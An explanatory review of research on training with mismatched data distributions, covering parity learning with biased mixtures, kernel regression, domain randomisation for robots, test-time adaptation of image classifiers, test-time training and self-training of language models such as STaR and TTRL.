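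One experiment tested this on a small language model with about 50 million parameters. The model had to apply a chain of made-up functions to a digit, and a few functions came up far more often than the rest. One version trained only on such chains. Another took 30% of its training data from exercises with a single function, in which every function was equally common. To reach a 6.5% error rate on chains of ten functions, the first version needed 4.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and the second 1.7 billion. The exercises were also simpler than the chains, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in tokens came from meeting rare functions more often and how much from practising one function at a time.

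### Revealing a hidden rule

The student in the exam example could have learned both topics from matched practice, but more slowly. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* that the main benefit of training on a different distribution is, in practice, often computational. Matched data may contain enough information to identify the right answer even when no practical algorithm can find it. Their main example is the parity function.

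Suppose someone secretly chooses 25 switches from a row of 50. Each switch can be up or down, and a lamp is green when an even number of the chosen switches are down and red otherwise. The learner sees the lamp's colour for many settings of the switches and has to predict the colour for new settings.

If each switch is set by a coin toss, no single switch gives the learner any information about the lamp. Moving a secret switch always changes the lamp, but the other 24 are random, so the lamp is green half the time whether that switch is up or down. Even 24 of the secret switches give no information without the last one. In principle, fewer than a hundred correct examples are enough to identify the secret group. But neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, and here a nearly right guess has as much error as a completely wrong one.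 If every label is correct, a program can solve linear equations instead of searching the roughly 126 trillion possible groups of 25, but once some labels are wrong, researchers widely believe that no algorithm is fast enough for long rows.

Now suppose each switch is up 98% of the time. A typical row has only one switch down, so the other switches no longer hide the effect of each secret one. The lamp is green about 69% of the time when a given secret switch is up and 31% when it is down. For a switch outside the group, the figure is 68% either way. The learner can therefore find the secret switches by checking every switch, one at a time.

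Coin tosses usually leave about 25 switches down, and a network trained only on biased rows almost never sees such a row. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) gives this as the reason that training only on biased rows fails on coin-toss rows. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues therefore used a mixture, half biased rows and half coin-toss rows. They trained an ordinary two-layer network on a million batches of 64 examples and compared the mixture with each kind of row alone. Only the network trained on the mixture learned to predict the lamp on coin-toss rows. This is a clear net gain, because the network trained entirely on coin-toss rows failed even though its training distribution was exactly the test distribution.

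The proofs don't cover ordinary training, so the evidence for it is experimental. One theorem shows that a purpose-built algorithm, which measures how strongly each switch is related to the lamp, can learn any parity from the mixture even with some wrong labels. The number of examples it needs grows only a little faster than the square of the number of switches. Another theorem covers a simplified form of gradient descent that trains one layer at a time, starts from specially chosen values, uses settings that depend on how many switches are secret, and needs a slightly different mixture. The number of examples in its guarantee grows roughly as the ninth power of the number of switches, which for 50 switches is about 2 × 10¹⁵, while the experiment used 64 million.

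The order of the examples may also matter. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that in some cases a network learns a parity in fewer steps from the same overall data if it sees the simpler, sparse inputs first. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues regard the overall mixture as the essential factor. The two findings are compatible, since a good mixture can make the rule learnable and a good order can speed up learning.

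In some problems, the bias doesn't need careful design. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) studies functions that depend on a many-dimensional input only through its position along one hidden direction. Some of these are very hard to learn from inputs centred on zero. Moving the centre by a small random amount makes all of them as easy to learn as a linear function, so they are hard only for rare choices of centre, such as zero.

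### Hiding the answer in the training data

A designer who already knew the secret switches could cheat. For each secret switch, the designer could double the usual frequency of the row where only that switch is down. A learner given this code could then identify the secret switches by counting rows, without using the lamp.

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues prove that if the training distribution may depend on the function to be learned, gradient descent on a specially built network can learn any function that a circuit of moderate size computes. They describe the construction as a form of "cheating", because the network extracts a coded message from the inputs and ignores the labels. It does not show which data help an ordinary network learn. They leave open whether a standard network could learn every such function from a well-chosen distribution.

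Their solution is to let the training distribution depend on the type of rule but not on the particular rule. The switch mixture meets this condition because every switch has the same bias, whether or not it is secret. They show that this kind of training, if the designer may pick the distribution at random, is about as powerful as letting a learner write a list of questions in advance and then see all the answers. In practice, someone has to supply correct labels for inputs that may never occur in normal use. Under standard assumptions, no distribution chosen this way makes every moderate-sized circuit learnable.

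*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that mismatched data can help even when the learner uses the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, as does much of cryptography. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, there are problems that no efficient algorithm can learn from matched data, but that an efficient algorithm can learn from some other distribution.

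The first proof uses the coding trick, which represents each bit of the answer by showing an input at either a basic frequency or twice that frequency. Pérez-Guijarro concedes that this may look artificial and gives a second proof without it. The function in that proof has a secret key of n bits, and its labels on n special inputs together give the key. For n = 50, a random input has about a 1 in 20 trillion chance of being special, so matched data practically never reveal the key. Training on the special inputs reveals it at once. The distribution over special inputs doesn't depend on the key, so it doesn't give away the answer, but the function was built to have a few extremely informative inputs. It is an open question whether natural problems have such inputs. Both proofs also depend on restricting learners to efficient algorithms, because a learner with unlimited computing time could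 solve these problems from a moderate number of matched examples.

### Mismatches that help and mismatches that hurt

Parities and secret keys are extreme cases, but kernel regression is a common method. It predicts the value for a new input from training examples, giving more weight to similar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for its average error when the training and test distributions differ. If the labels contain no errors, this is the error with matched distributions plus a term for the mismatch. That term can be positive or negative, so a mismatch can raise or lower the error.

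They first kept the training distribution fixed and changed the test distribution, using images of handwritten 8s and 9s. Some test distributions gave a lower error than the matched one and others a higher error, but a lower error here only means that the test became easier. Their next experiment is better evidence of a net gain, because they fixed the test distribution and searched for the best distribution from which to draw 30 training images. The search favoured typical digits, close to the average of their class, and the error fell. With larger training sets, however, the distribution chosen for 30 images could do worse than an ordinary random sample, because a learner with many examples also needs unusual ones.

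Canatar and colleagues list as a limitation that the search used the exact test distribution, which developers may not know when they train. The search also used the correct label of every image in the pool, so the experiment shows that a better training distribution exists but doesn't show that a developer could find it without those labels.

The amount of unusual data also matters. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that adding out-of-distribution examples can reduce errors at first and then increase them. In their simplest case, the learner has to separate two groups of numbers and puts the cut-off halfway between the two group averages. The right cut-off is 0. With only 100 examples from the target distribution, the averages are imprecise, so the cut-off is usually somewhat off. The learner also receives m examples in which everything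 is 1.6 higher. With a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the average squared error of the cut-off is

100/(100 + m) + [1.6m/(100 + m)]².

The first term is the error from random variation, which shrinks as examples are added. The second is the error from the shifted examples pulling the cut-off upwards. The total is 1.00 with no shifted examples, 0.90 with 28 and 1.14 with 100. De Silva and colleagues found the lowest classification error with about 28 shifted examples.

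The same pattern appeared in neural networks. When the target task was to tell birds from cats, slightly rotated pictures kept helping as their number grew, but large numbers of strongly rotated pictures did harm. As more sketches were added, they first helped and then hurt a network learning to recognise dogs, elephants and horses from ten photographs of each. The initial benefit shrank or disappeared when the network had more target examples.

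These gains differ from the ones in the exam and the switches because the learner with unusual examples had more data in total than the learner without them. In one experiment, De Silva and colleagues also compared adding pictures from another source with adding the same number of target pictures. Both reduced the error, but the target pictures reduced it more, so the unusual data were a useful but weaker substitute for scarce target data.

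If developers know which examples are unusual, they can give them less weight, and the error keeps falling as more of them arrive. They need some spare target data to choose the weight. When the unusual examples couldn't be identified, standard remedies such as cropping and flipping the pictures, tuning the training settings and pretraining on relevant images didn't stop the error from rising as those examples accumulated.

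### Domain randomisation in robotics

Robot developers routinely train on data that doesn't match real conditions, because practice on real robots is slow and expensive. A simulated robot can practise millions of times, but simulated friction, lighting and cameras never quite match real ones. In domain randomisation, developers vary these properties during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the visual version to 2017, when researchers trained a detector entirely on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

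Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect on a current type of robot model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces arm movements. For each of five tabletop tasks, they trained versions of the model on 100 simulated demonstrations, varying different properties in each version: the background, the lighting, the irrelevant objects on the table, the camera position and the table height. They then tested the models on a real robot without giving them any real demonstrations of the tasks. The study took more than 10,000 real trials. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

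| Task | Nothing varied | Table height varied | All five varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 2.7% | 36.9% | 49.7% |
| Place an empty cup | 5.4% | 24.8% | 41.0% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0.0% | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| Stack two bowls | 26.2% | 49.6% | 63.1% |
| Move two bottles | 1.5% | 15.4% | 23.8% |
| Average | 7.2% | 26.6% | 37.8% |

Every version used the same number of demonstrations, so extra data can't explain the improvement. Varying the table height or camera position helped more than varying colours and lights, probably because the model had to learn how an object's position relates to the arm's movement. The real robot was new to every version, so this is a case of transfer, though an assisted one, because the researchers varied backgrounds, lighting and irrelevant objects both in training and in the real tests.

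Practice helped even without randomisation. In a separate comparison, practising by trial and error in an unvaried simulation raised a modified model's average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4%, and practising in a varied simulation raised it to 42.8%. The study also had no version trained on real demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether varied simulation is better than matched data. Simulation's main advantage is still its price. In another study that He and Xu describe, robots trained in simulations reconstructed from real scenes succeeded 86.25% of the time, against 97.5% for robots trained on real data.

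Too much variation can hurt performance, because a robot trained to cope with every possible floor may walk cautiously on all of them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of randomisation for a walking robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one.

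*ARSTAG* (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on a simulated task of picking up a screw. When the background changed, a robot trained on varied backgrounds succeeded in 77.5% of the test layouts, and one trained without them never succeeded. When the background stayed the same, the robot with varied training did worse, succeeding in 72.5% of layouts compared with 87.5% for the other. That difference is only 6 layouts out of 40, so some of it may be chance. If the measured rates are accurate, a robot with varied training succeeds more often overall when the background changes in more than about 16% of uses.

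Wider training can also look better than it is. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate, and the banana could start anywhere in a 10 cm window. Training on a 20 cm window instead of a 10 cm one raised the best model's success rate from 30% to 50%, and a 30 cm window gave 40%. But the wider windows also had more demonstrations (300 for 10 cm, 1,200 for 20 cm and 2,700 for 30 cm), and each result came from only ten trials, so the gain could be due to the extra demonstrations or to luck.

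Domain randomisation remains a standard method, but developers now usually combine it with others. According to He and Xu, the two main ones are correcting the simulator with measurements from the real robot and letting the robot adjust to its surroundings during use. They note that researchers still need controlled comparisons to separate the contribution of each method. They also conclude that more randomisation does the least to close the gap between simulation and reality for cloth and other soft objects. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that "broader is not always better" and advises developers to measure the robot as accurately as they can, then randomise only what remains uncertain. Some systems set the ranges automatically, widening each one once the robot performs well enough within it. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this approach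 and reports a study in which adding simulated data to scarce real data multiplied success by two to seven. The benefit then levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too.

### The need to know the target

Even when developers know where a robot fails, training it on randomly varied data may be a poor fix. *Fail2Progress* (2025) compared two ways of making training data to target a robot's failures, in tasks with three, five or seven objects. One kept the robot's actions the same and randomised the objects and their surroundings, which led to an average success rate of 48%. The other chose the data by statistical inference from the failures, which led to 86%. So a person or program has to work out what training data would address the failures, as well as notice them.

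Spending extra hours on the smaller topic can also help when the designer's knowledge of the test is slightly wrong. Suppose the history exam turns out to be half European and half Chinese history. The student who divided the hours 75 to 25 between Europe and China gets 2.7% of the questions wrong, and the student who divided them 90 to 10 gets 5.6% wrong. If the whole exam is on European history, the first student does only slightly worse than the second, with an error of 1.3% instead of 1.1%. But if the examiners add questions on Indian history, neither student has studied it, and no division of the hours between Europe and China would have helped.

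## Adapting to unlabelled data during use

When developers can't foresee what data a model will receive, they can let the model change after release. The new inputs arrive without correct answers, so any learning has to rely on the inputs themselves and the model's own outputs. This is called test-time adaptation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a kind of learning, separate from methods that only use more computation on each question, such as drawing several answers and picking one. Those methods usually leave the model unchanged.

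### Three ways to adapt an image classifier

An image classifier contains many channels, each of which responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur. A normalisation layer rescales each channel's values. It subtracts the channel's average μ, divides by its standard deviation σ (a measure of spread), multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β:

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β.

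A frozen model normalises each channel with the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) from its training pictures. Suppose a channel had μ = 10 and σ = 2 in training, but has μ = 6 and σ = 1 in fog. A value of 7 is high for a foggy picture, but the training statistics turn it into (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, which is low. The simplest adaptation recalculates μ and σ from each incoming batch of pictures, so the same value becomes (7 − 6)/1 = +1. This needs no labels or training, but the batch has to be fairly large and varied, because if every picture shows a dog, the new statistics reflect dogs as well as fog.

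Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a training step that makes the model's answers more confident. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. If a model gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the entropy is 0.61 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). At 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.50 nats. Tent treats that change as progress whether or not the picture shows a cat.

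Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are generally right more often and heavier damage to an image tends to raise entropy. Tent renormalises each batch, classifies it, and then adjusts γ and β by one small step that lowers the batch's average entropy, so the adjustment affects only later batches. Since γ and β make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, most of what the model learned in training stays in place. Using a whole batch also makes it harder to lower entropy by simply giving all the probability to whichever class is already ahead, which is the easiest way to do it for a single image.

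"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" tests the method on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog. At the worst severity, the frozen model got 40.8% of the pictures wrong. Renormalisation alone reduced this to 17.3%, and Tent, which adds the entropy step, reduced it to 14.3%. The entropy step therefore contributed only 3 points of the 26.5-point improvement. Tent can also make a bad model worse. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, its error was 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. Tent makes a model more confident in its answers, so if most of them are wrong, most of the added confidence goes to wrong answers.

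*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more selective method called EATA. It skips pictures whose output entropy is above 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes (2.76 nats for 1,000 classes), and gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. It also skips pictures whose output is too similar to a running average of the model's outputs, because they would add little new information.

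EATA's third part is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

λ × Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)².

Here θ_i is a parameter's current value, θ_i⁰ is its original value, ω_i is its importance for ordinary pictures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a parameter of importance 4 by 0.1 adds 16 times as much to the penalty as moving one of importance 0.25 equally far. Estimating importance would normally require labelled training data. Niu and colleagues instead collect up to 2,000 unlabelled pictures that resemble the training data and treat the original model's answers, called pseudo-labels, as correct. A parameter's importance is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that parameter.

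On ImageNet-C, a similar test with 1,000 classes, the two filters lowered the error under severe noise from Tent's 71.6% to 65.0%, while training on only 19,121 of the 50,000 pictures. The advantage was greater when 15 kinds of severe damage were mixed together. The frozen model classified 18.0% of pictures correctly, Tent 2.3% and EATA 26.6%. EATA still needed batches. When pictures arrived one at a time under severe noise, both Tent and EATA had an accuracy of 0.1%, below the frozen model's 2.2%. Using the 64 most recent pictures as a batch raised their accuracy to about 30%.

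### How much of the lost accuracy returns

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared the three methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C (15 kinds of damage at five severities), with 10,000 pictures in each. Every method started each condition with a fresh copy of the same classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Severity | Frozen | Renormalised | EATA | Tent |
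|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| 5 (worst) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 81.4 |

Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 points over the frozen model, while renormalisation alone raised it by 12.17. The gains were largest where the frozen model was weakest. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56.49% to 81.42%. It added 28 points on noise but only 5 on weather effects. In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent reached 66.96%, compared with 27.08% for the frozen model.

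Tent's lead over renormalisation is small but probably real on this benchmark, because it appears at all five severities. Guha Majumdar and Saha consider the ranking of the three methods uncertain because the confidence intervals for their gains overlap, but those intervals are wide mainly because some conditions are much harder than others, and every method faced the same conditions.

The EATA column is weak evidence about the method Niu and colleagues designed. Guha Majumdar and Saha skipped any picture whose output had a similarity above 0.05 to the running average, but Niu and colleagues used that cut-off for 1,000 classes and 0.4 for ten. If the running average is spread evenly over ten classes, no output can have a similarity below 1/√10, or about 0.32. A cut-off of 0.05 would then exclude almost every picture, which would explain why EATA's accuracy differed from that of plain renormalisation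 by only 0.09 points on average.

Adaptation lowered accuracy in 6 conditions for Tent and in 7 for each of the others. All of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the frozen model was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small, such as 1.14 points for Tent on the mildest change in brightness. But these conditions would be common for a camera that mostly takes good pictures.

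The classifier came from *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark with a public collection of models, and its listed accuracy on undamaged pictures is 94.78%. The frozen model averaged 73.46% on the damaged pictures, a drop of 21.3 points. Tent restored 13.3 of those points, or about 62%. Even at the mildest severity, Tent remained almost 4 points below the accuracy on undamaged pictures. Tent therefore recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the study can't show a net gain because it had no control that trained further on undamaged pictures.

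### How errors build up

Starting afresh for each kind of damage keeps mistakes from accumulating, but in continuous use a model carries its changes forward. Suppose it gives a blurred cat a 60% chance of being a dog. Tent adjusts the shared parameters to make that answer more confident, and the next blurred cat becomes more likely to get the same wrong label. Nothing in the unlabelled pictures corrects the error. If a two-class model answers "dog" with certainty every time, its entropy is zero, the best possible score by Tent's measure, even if half the pictures show cats. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) say in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that the process usually ends with the model giving only a few answers, whatever the input.

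Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such collapse in a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six kinds of severe damage without a reset. Tent scored 74.37% on one kind of noise the first time and 76.37% when it returned after 160 batches of other damage. This gain may not be evidence of lasting improvement, because Tent had probably already trained on the same pictures. Renormalisation, which carries nothing over from earlier batches, scored exactly 72.46% both times, which suggests that the two sets of pictures were identical.

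A stream of 256 batches is also short. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with runs of 7.5 million pictures, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Each picture has two kinds of damage, and over a run one fades in small steps while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. Press and colleagues chose the combinations to keep a frozen model's accuracy close to 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a run, so a drop in an adapting model's accuracy is not due to harder pictures.

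They defined collapse as performing worse than the frozen model. They tested several methods, including CoTTA, which was designed in 2022 for long streams. CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly changing copy of the model, averages them over altered versions of each picture, and resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for one standard network.

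| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Renormalised | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent and CoTTA did worse than no adaptation at every difficulty, and renormalisation beat both without any training. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, CoTTA still beat the frozen model, 34.0% to 18.0%. EATA avoided collapse on the longer benchmark but was less dependable in other experiments. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, it scored 38.5% on the medium runs, below the frozen model's 42.0%. When Lim and colleagues reran EATA on the original kind of network, it scored 0.82% on the hard runs, below the frozen model's 1.27%.

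RDumb, a deliberately simple method, adapts with EATA's two filters and returns the whole model to its original weights after every 1,000 steps. In 2023 it matched or beat every more elaborate method that Press and colleagues tried, so keeping what a model had learned over a long stream was no better than regularly discarding it. Resets limit the damage from errors, but they also prevent the model from accumulating any benefit.

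### Choosing when to reset

A fixed schedule can trigger a reset when the model is doing well, or too late to prevent harm. Lim and colleagues therefore reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, they average the model's raw scores for every class, convert the averages into probabilities p_c, and calculate Σ p_c log p_c, the negative of the entropy. The result is −2.30 when the probabilities are spread evenly over ten classes and −0.69 when they are split evenly between two. A reset occurs when the result rises above its own moving average. If the data consist mostly of cats, the moving average rises too, so a steady imbalance doesn't keep triggering resets.

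Errors from wrong pseudo-labels tend to affect the layers nearest the output first, so the method resets those layers and keeps the earlier ones. When the warning is stronger, it resets more layers, working back from the output. It also pulls parameters that were important for earlier conditions towards their accumulated past values.

Lim and colleagues added these resets to ROID, a 2024 method that keeps blending the adapting weights with the original ones. On the hard CCC runs, ROID scored 12.48% without resets, 15.41% with a full reset every 1,000 steps and 22.21% with the new scheme. On the easy runs, all three versions were within 2 points of each other. In a separate test on hard runs, replacing either part of the scheme lowered the score, from 21.36% to 17.16% with regularly timed resets and to 15.99% when every reset covered the whole network.

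In another experiment, the model went through the same four kinds of damage 20 times. With the new scheme, accuracy rose from 35.66% on the first visit to 42.96% on the last. With full resets every 1,000 steps it barely changed, from 35.60% to 35.75%, and with no resets it rose to 38.02%. The model did improve with experience, but on damage it had already encountered many times, so this isn't carry-over to new kinds of damage. On a second dataset, accuracy rose only from 46.13% to 46.32%.

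In *SloMo-Fast*, Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) argue that such resets do harm when old conditions return, because they erase what the model had learned about them. Their method uses two extra copies of the model to supply pseudo-labels, one that adjusts quickly to new conditions and one that changes slowly and retains what it learned about older ones. They report an average error of 34.7% over 11 test settings, at least 1.5% better than competing methods. Resets do erase useful knowledge, but they can still be worthwhile if they also remove enough errors. Over the 20 visits, ROID improved more with partial resets than with none, which is evidence against the claim that resets do harm.

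### Predicting which corrections will help

Another approach leaves the model frozen and corrects its answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, call their version GAIN. It keeps a running summary of how pictures of each class have recently looked to the network, including an average position for the class among the network's internal features. For a new picture, there are then two sets of probabilities: s from the frozen model and q from the summary. GAIN combines them as

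p ∝ s^(1−λ) × q^λ.

GAIN keeps the frozen model's answer when λ = 0 and replaces it with the correction when λ = 1. For each picture, it calculates a more cautious version of q that allows for uncertainty about the class averages, then chooses the λ that would give the best expected score if that version were right.

In an invented example with two classes, the frozen model gives "cat" a probability of 60%, the summary gives it 20% and the cautious version gives it 30%. The best λ is about 0.7, which makes the final answer 30% cat. If the cautious version had given "cat" 65%, λ would be 0 and the final answer would be the frozen model's 60%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the expected benefit is only as reliable as the statistical model behind it and doesn't guarantee a minimum real benefit.

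On a continuous stream of severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, GAIN raised accuracy from the frozen model's 44.2% to 61.9%. Calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose only from 5.4% to 6.0%. Tent reached just 49.0% accuracy and raised calibration error to 12.8%, as one might expect from a method that rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right.

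Most of GAIN's improvement came from the running summary. Always replacing the frozen answer with the correction gave 58.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 11.2%, while a fixed λ of 0.5 gave 59.7% and 8.9%. Choosing λ for each picture improved accuracy by about 2 points over the best simple rule, and improved calibration more. Over ten passes through the same kinds of damage, GAIN did not collapse, but its accuracy rose only from 61.9% to about 62.5% after the first pass and then stayed level.

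### Training on a single input

Test-time training trains a model for one particular input or task before the model answers, which goes further than making small adjustments over a stream of inputs. It works especially well when the input contains a way to check the answer. For example, a fast MRI scan takes only some of the measurements needed for a full picture, and a neural network fills in the rest. In *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) trained such a network on knee scans and tested it on brain scans.

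For each new scan, one method calculates what the scanner would have measured if the network's picture were correct, then trains the network to reduce the difference from the real measurements. It holds back some measurements and stops training when the error on those begins to rise. A wrong picture can conflict with the real measurements, whereas Tent has no physical evidence against which to check a confident label.

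The table gives the results on brain scans, scored by image similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The versions with test-time training also used the measurement check during their original training.

| | Trained on knees | Trained on brains |
|---|---|---|
| Without test-time training | 0.8521 | 0.9187 |
| With test-time training | 0.9225 | 0.9234 |

The adapted knee network did better than the ordinary brain network but slightly worse than the brain network with the same method, so the shift produced no net gain. The same was true when the shift was a different hospital, scanning mode or number of measurements. Across the four shifts, the method closed between 87% and 99% of the gap between training on the wrong data and training on the right data.

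Test-time training also helped the brain network, even though its data had not shifted. An improvement over a frozen model on shifted data may therefore have little to do with the shift.

### Specialising without a shift

*Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such gains in large models. It proposes that even a very large model has too little capacity to represent everything in its training data precisely, so it has to use the same internal features for many concepts. Suppose one feature responds to both wheels and clock faces. A model for all pictures can't treat the feature as strong evidence for a bus, because it would then mistake clocks for buses. For a picture of a street, the model can safely rely on that feature more, and test-time training lets it do so by temporarily giving up accuracy on clocks.

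One method finds labelled training examples similar to the new input, briefly trains the model on them, makes a prediction, and then discards the changes to the model. Because it uses the labels of those examples, it doesn't depend on the model's own guesses about the unlabelled input. In the image tests, the original classifier had already trained on the data these examples came from, so new information can't explain the gain.

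On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, retraining only the last layer in this way raised accuracy from 98.57% to 99.01%, cutting errors by nearly a third. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 78.33% to 79.39%, cutting errors by about 5%. The training and test images came from the same distribution, so distribution shift cannot explain either gain.

The specialised versions did worse on other inputs. When Hübotter and colleagues tested ten of them, chosen at random, on the full test set, average accuracy fell to 36.38% on MNIST and 77.04% on ImageNet. A developer who kept one of these versions would lose far more accuracy than specialising had gained, at least on MNIST.

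They also tested whether a neighbourhood needs only a few concepts. They used a second network to represent each ImageNet picture by 16 active concepts out of a possible 4,096. The 50 nearest neighbours of a picture together had about 180 active concepts, but a classifier restricted to about 40 of them did as well as an unrestricted one (72.64% and 72.56% accuracy), and both beat the general classifier by more than a point. Using only the concepts active in the test picture gave 71.51%, hardly better than the general classifier, so the choice of concepts mattered. These results fit the account, although the concepts come from a trained network and may not match the ones the classifier uses.

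The mathematical version assumes that the correct answer is a weighted sum of concepts and that few of them are active at once. Let d₁ be the number of concepts, d₂ the smaller number of features available to represent them, s the number of concepts active in an input, and k the number of neighbours. In a case that Hübotter and colleagues constructed, a single general model has an average squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, that is 0.875, when always answering zero would give 1. For a specialised model, they prove that the squared error is at most proportional to

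σ² × s × log(d₁/s) / k,

where σ² is the amount of noise in the labels. The number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm, so a huge number of irrelevant ones does little harm. More neighbours help too, but only while they are similar enough to share the same few concepts. The proof assumes that test-time training finds a solution with few concepts, which the experiments support but don't establish in general.

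If limited capacity is the cause, larger models should benefit less from specialising, and they did. The gap between specialised and general models shrank as the models got larger on MNIST, on ImageNet and in language modelling. In the language test, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for one step on each of the 50 sequences most similar to the test text, drawn from the Pile, a collection of 210 million text sequences. This changed about 1% of the parameters and improved the models' predictions of the test text. The language result is weaker evidence for specialisation than the image results, because some of those sequences may have been new to Qwen2.5.

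Other methods use no labelled neighbours and instead train a language model on the answer it gives most often to a test question, which again risks reinforcing mistakes. Searching for neighbours and training on them takes time for every input, and a larger general model might achieve the same improvement. Hübotter and colleagues do not establish the model size and computing budget at which test-time training becomes the better choice.

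## Self-training on problems harder than those already solved

A language model can also produce its own training examples. In self-training, the model answers a set of problems, a filter discards answers that look wrong, the model trains on the rest, and the improved model starts the next round. Developers hope that each round lets the model solve slightly harder problems, and that training on those solutions prepares it for even harder ones.

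The main difficulty is that the model's own answers serve as the labels, and they are least reliable on problems that are new to it. Suppose a model gets 95% of three-digit sums right but only 20% of four-digit ones. If it trains on all its answers to four-digit sums, 80% of those examples will be wrong. How far self-training can go therefore depends on how well a filter removes wrong answers before training.

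### Filtering by known answers

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used problems that came with correct final answers but no worked solutions. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, a few worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning for each problem before answering. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on it, and had that copy attempt the problems again.

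A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning reached that answer, they added the reasoning to the training data without the hint.

At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds of self-training with hints, it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right. A copy trained on 10,000 sums to give only the total got 76.3%. Without hints, the model did badly on each length until it had mastered the one before. In another run, the researchers added longer sums partway through, and the model then solved many sums with nine or ten digits, although it had never trained on any that long.

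The filter checks only the final answer. Faulty arithmetic almost always gives a wrong total, but a guess on a multiple-choice question can be right. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of problems and guesses on the rest. With five options per question, it guesses correctly on another 18%, so 18 of every 28 solutions that pass the filter are guesses. With two options, 45 of every 55 are. The method still helped on a five-option test of common sense, where it scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for a copy of GPT-J trained on the answers alone. But Zelikman and colleagues describe two-option questions as an open problem.

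The need for known answers also limits the method to hard problems that someone has already solved or whose solutions a program can check.

### Filtering by majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents test-time reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model without known answers. The model answers each test question 64 times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with new samples.

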